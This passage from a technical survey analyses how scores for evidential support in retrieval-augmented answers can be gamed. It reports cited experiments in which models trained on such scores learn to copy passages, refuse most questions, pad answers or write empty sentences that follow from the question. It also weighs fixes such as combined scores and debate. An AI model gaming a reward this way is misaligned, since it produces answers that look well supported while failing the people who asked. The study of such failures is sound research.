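A score could also reward both support and the other qualities of a good answer. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) adds fact checks to a preference score. How well this works depends on the weight given to the checks, w, as the Marrow Bay answers show. Let the combined score be the preference score plus w times the share of claims the quotation supports.

| Candidate | Preference | Share supported | Combined, w = 1 | Combined, w = 3 |
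|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track repairs | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Track repairs and buses | 1.9 | 2/3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Fire at the depot | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Bare date | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The combination never picks the answer that gives only the date over the one about the track repairs, so it fixes the fault of ranking by support alone. It rejects the answer about the buses only if w is above 2.4. If that answer had 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim, with the same preference score, w would have to exceed 16, because one unsupported claim in 20 barely lowers the average.

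A stricter rule would discard every candidate with an unsupported claim and rank the rest by preference. GopherCite's raters were told to do something similar. But the checker's false alarms would add up in long answers. If it wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims, independently of one another, a fully supported answer would be kept 90% of the time if it has one claim, but only 35% of the time if it has ten. As a side effect, the system would favor short answers.

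Two studies trained models with rewards for evidential support and correctness instead of preference. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) rewarded a search agent for right answers and for reasoning that follows from the retrieved pages. Its reasoning was about 14% more faithful to the pages than that of a similar agent rewarded only for right answers, with no loss of accuracy. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave credit for supported reasoning steps only when the final answer was right. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of answers faithful to the supplied text rose from 66% to 80%, and the accuracy score rose from 45 to 62.

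In one of Nie and colleagues' comparison models, trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, the faithful share rose to 77% while accuracy fell to 39. Both studies used answer keys in training, but a reranker has no key for a user's question. It would need a score trained to predict correctness, like the one Fanconi and colleagues used.

### Copying

A sentence copied from the retrieved passages is almost certain to be supported by them. Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim matches of five words or more, and authored otherwise. They tested answers by Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to questions from ASQA, a dataset whose long answers should contain several expected facts. Their checker marked 15.3% of authored sentences as unsupported, compared with 4.2% of copied ones. Human labels on another dataset showed a larger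 relative gap, 12.2% compared with 1.9%.

The checker is therefore right to favor copied sentences. The trouble comes from using the share of supported sentences as a measure of quality. If s_a and s_c are the supported shares of authored and copied sentences, and ρ is the copied share of the answer, then

score = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a).

Using the figures for Qwen, an answer with no copied sentences would score 84.7% on average, one with half its sentences copied would score 90.3%, and one with all of them copied would score 95.8%. The score rises by 11 points even though the model is no better at writing supported sentences itself.

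Pham and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to raise this score. They also tested two penalties separately, one for moving away from the original model and one for copying. The table shows results on ASQA, with all values except length in percent.

| Training | Support score | Words copied | Length in words | Refusals | Expected facts present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
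| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support score only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With penalty for moving away | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Each time, the support score rose while the answers contained fewer of the expected facts. Penalizing copying led the model to decline most questions. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the support score alone, learned to write sentences such as "A film was made," which follow from the question itself. Its answers scored 99.8% for support but contained only 0.5% of the expected facts.

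Their remedy gives a sentence credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, the passages support it, and it says more than the question already does. It also scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gets no benefit from appearing in a good answer. They trained four models this way and tested each on five datasets. In the median case, the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and answers contained 46% more such sentences that were supported. Human annotators found 24.8% of one model's sentences unsupported after training, down from 33.2%. Two language models rated the answers about as highly as the original models' answers, so support improved without a visible loss in usefulness.

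The trained models refused less often even when the passages did not contain an answer, and in those cases the judge preferred the original model's refusal. Another limitation is that a close paraphrase counts as authored. Pham and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters. They applied the three conditions for credit only in training, although the conditions could also be used to rank candidates.

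An ordinary support score favors answers that copy the source, which is useful when someone wants the exact words, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge. Copying becomes a problem when the sentence that is easiest to copy doesn't answer the question, as in GopherCite's reply about strawberry seeds.

### True but irrelevant claims

A score that counts supported claims can also reward padding, like the reward mentioned earlier that rose with filler claims. That reward belongs to FactGRPO, one of five methods of training for factual accuracy that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduces. It depends mainly on

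supported claims / (1 + all claims).

An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 scores 0.67 and one with 16 out of 20 scores 0.76, although both have 80% precision. In the reproduction, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

That figure is the lowest among the methods that answer at length, and the others reached up to 46%. The untrained model's biographies also contained padding. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision by about 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for FactGRPO. The labels also overstate the problem somewhat, because human annotators agreed with the language model that judged relevance on only 55% of the claims it had removed.

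To compare the methods fairly, the researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of them. They tested it on 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA, on TruthfulQA, on 490 biographies and on 248 other requests for information. Almost nothing improved significantly over the untrained model. There were two exceptions, both on biographies after irrelevant claims had been removed:

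- FactGRPO's F1 score, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, rose from 0.325 to 0.342.
- The precision of a method called FAITH rose from 0.283 to 0.372, but its responses contained only 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 10.6 for the untrained model.

FAITH's result shows how brevity can pass for accuracy. Its training favors one-word answers, which offer little that a checker could reject.

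The reproductions are weak evidence against the original claims because the researchers trained small add-on weights instead of the full models, ran each method once, and had smaller budgets, with FactGRPO getting a tenth of its published training. Some results held up in the original settings. FLAME reached a higher factual score on biographies than its paper reports, 54.2 against 47.9. But its answers won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons against those of a model trained without the factual part, while the original paper reported 51.2%. This suggests that the factual part made answers less helpful, an effect the original paper did not find.

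### Which faults reranking shares

A reranker can only return answers the model has already sampled. Some of the faults above therefore also affect reranking, while others appear only when a model is trained on the score.

Pham and colleagues drew eight answers per question from four untrained models on four datasets. Picking the answer with the highest support score also increased copying in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, though they do not report by how much. Combining several checkers in an ensemble would probably not prevent this, because two other checkers they tried also accepted copied sentences more readily, one in every combination and the other in all but one.

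Scoring evidential support can also favor short answers. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, and half of a question's candidates make one claim while the other half make ten. A one-claim candidate then has a 90% chance of a perfect score, and a ten-claim candidate has about a 35% chance, so about 72% of the candidates with perfect scores make only one claim. Picking at random among the perfect scores would therefore favor short answers, although the model's claims are equally reliable at both lengths.

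An answer that makes no claims, such as a refusal, has no share of supported claims, so its score has to be set by a separate rule. The VeriScore evaluation counts it as zero. Excluding such answers would have raised FAITH's precision on the requests for information from 0.101 to 0.781. A reranker that gave refusals a perfect score would return them often. If each sample had a 6% chance of being a refusal, 64 samples would include at least one 98% of the time.

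Padding can win too if the score grows with the number of supported claims, as FactGRPO's does, because untrained models already produce it.

In Chuang and colleagues' experiments, training amplified a small bias toward longer citations. Selection lengthened citations by about 10 tokens on average and raised F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 68.8. When the researchers trained the model to prefer the selected citations, citations grew to 153 tokens and F1 fell to 60.5, below the original 64.1. To correct this, they added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until both versions were equally long, and training then raised F1 to 71.5. But with four times as many training examples, citations grew to 195 tokens even with this balancing, and F1 fell to 64.4.

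Pham and colleagues found a similar effect in pairs of answers that copied to almost the same degree. Choosing the better-supported answer from such a pair can increase copying only very slightly. Yet training on the pairs raised the copied share of the model's words from 38.8% to 44.9%, so the model had generalized from something correlated with copying.

The film template is even further from what selection alone would do. Best-of-64 can make an answer at most 64 times as common, so it cannot turn a sentence the model almost never writes into its usual reply.

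### When the source misleads

Even a perfect support checker would accept a claim that rests on a false source. Pham and colleagues note that a copied sentence is only as reliable as the page it came from, and Xu and colleagues say that their score does not measure whether retrieved text is accurate. GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to invite misconceptions, showed how often supported answers can be false on such questions.

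Selective quotation is easier to address, since the missing context is on the same page. A checker that reads the whole page about the castle would see that parish records show no such fire. SelfCite's score also uses the whole page, but it could make selective quotation worse. Suppose the model states that the castle burned down in 1702. It gives this statement a probability of 0.60 after reading only the misleading sentence, 0.05 after reading all three sentences, because the last one contradicts the statement, and 0.01 after reading none of them. For simplicity, suppose the probability is also 0.01 when only the misleading sentence is removed. Citing that sentence alone then scores log(0.60/0.01), or 4.1, while citing the whole passage scores log(0.05/0.01), or 1.6. The misleading citation scores higher because the model gives the statement a higher probability when the contradicting sentence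 is left out.

Xu and colleagues' formula penalizes contradictions heavily, but it has a related weakness because it keeps only each claim's highest score across all the passages. Suppose a second page reports that Marrow Bay's tram passengers increased every year until 1936, and the classifier gives an 80% probability that this contradicts the claim about the buses. With the same weights as before, that pair would score about −1.7. The earlier sentence about 1936, which doesn't mention buses, still scores −0.50, so the formula keeps −0.50 and the contradiction has no effect. A designer could avoid this by recording the strongest support and the strongest contradiction separately.

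An answer's factuality score can depend more on the sources a checker consults than on the model that wrote the answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked biography claims against web search results, then again against the subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that answered at length, and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. Many of the rest may be true details that the articles omit, but the checker gives them the same label as false claims.

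### Letting a second model argue the other side

Someone could also look for evidence that the first model left out. Irving, the GopherCite co-author, had earlier helped propose debate, a method in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. In a version for reranking, a second model would receive the winning answer, its quotation and the full page, and would search for the strongest evidence against the answer. A person or a checker would then see both quotations before the system showed the answer.

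In the castle example, the second model only has to quote the next sentence on the page. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where raters had three minutes and a passage too long to read in that time, a second model could have pointed them to the parts that the first model's argument left out. False sources are harder to deal with. If one page dates the Carrow Point light to 1817 and another to 1871, the judge learns that they disagree but still has to decide which page to trust. And the second model has nothing to quote if no source contradicts a false claim, such as the claim that energy drinks give people wings.

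A skilled opponent could also persuade a judge to reject a correct answer. The opponent's evidence would need the same check as the first model's, because a quotation against an answer can be as selective as one supporting it.

Some evidence comes from question answering, but it concerns a different use of debate. Xu and colleagues compared their own system with others, including Debate-Augmented RAG (Hu and colleagues, 2025). Debate-Augmented RAG's answers exactly matched the answer key 30.8% of the time on average, compared with 25.8% for plain retrieval. It beat plain retrieval by between 5 and 14 points on each of the four datasets that require combining documents, but did worse on Natural Questions (36.8% against 39.4%). A much simpler method that avoids retrieving repetitive passages averaged 34.3%.

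These figures come from the developers of a competing system. The debate system also adjusts what it retrieves as it goes, so its gain may come from finding better pages. To test debate as a safeguard for reranking, researchers would have to keep the candidates and pages fixed and include some false and selectively quoted sources. They would then count how often the opponent's evidence leads the judge to reject false answers, and how often true ones.
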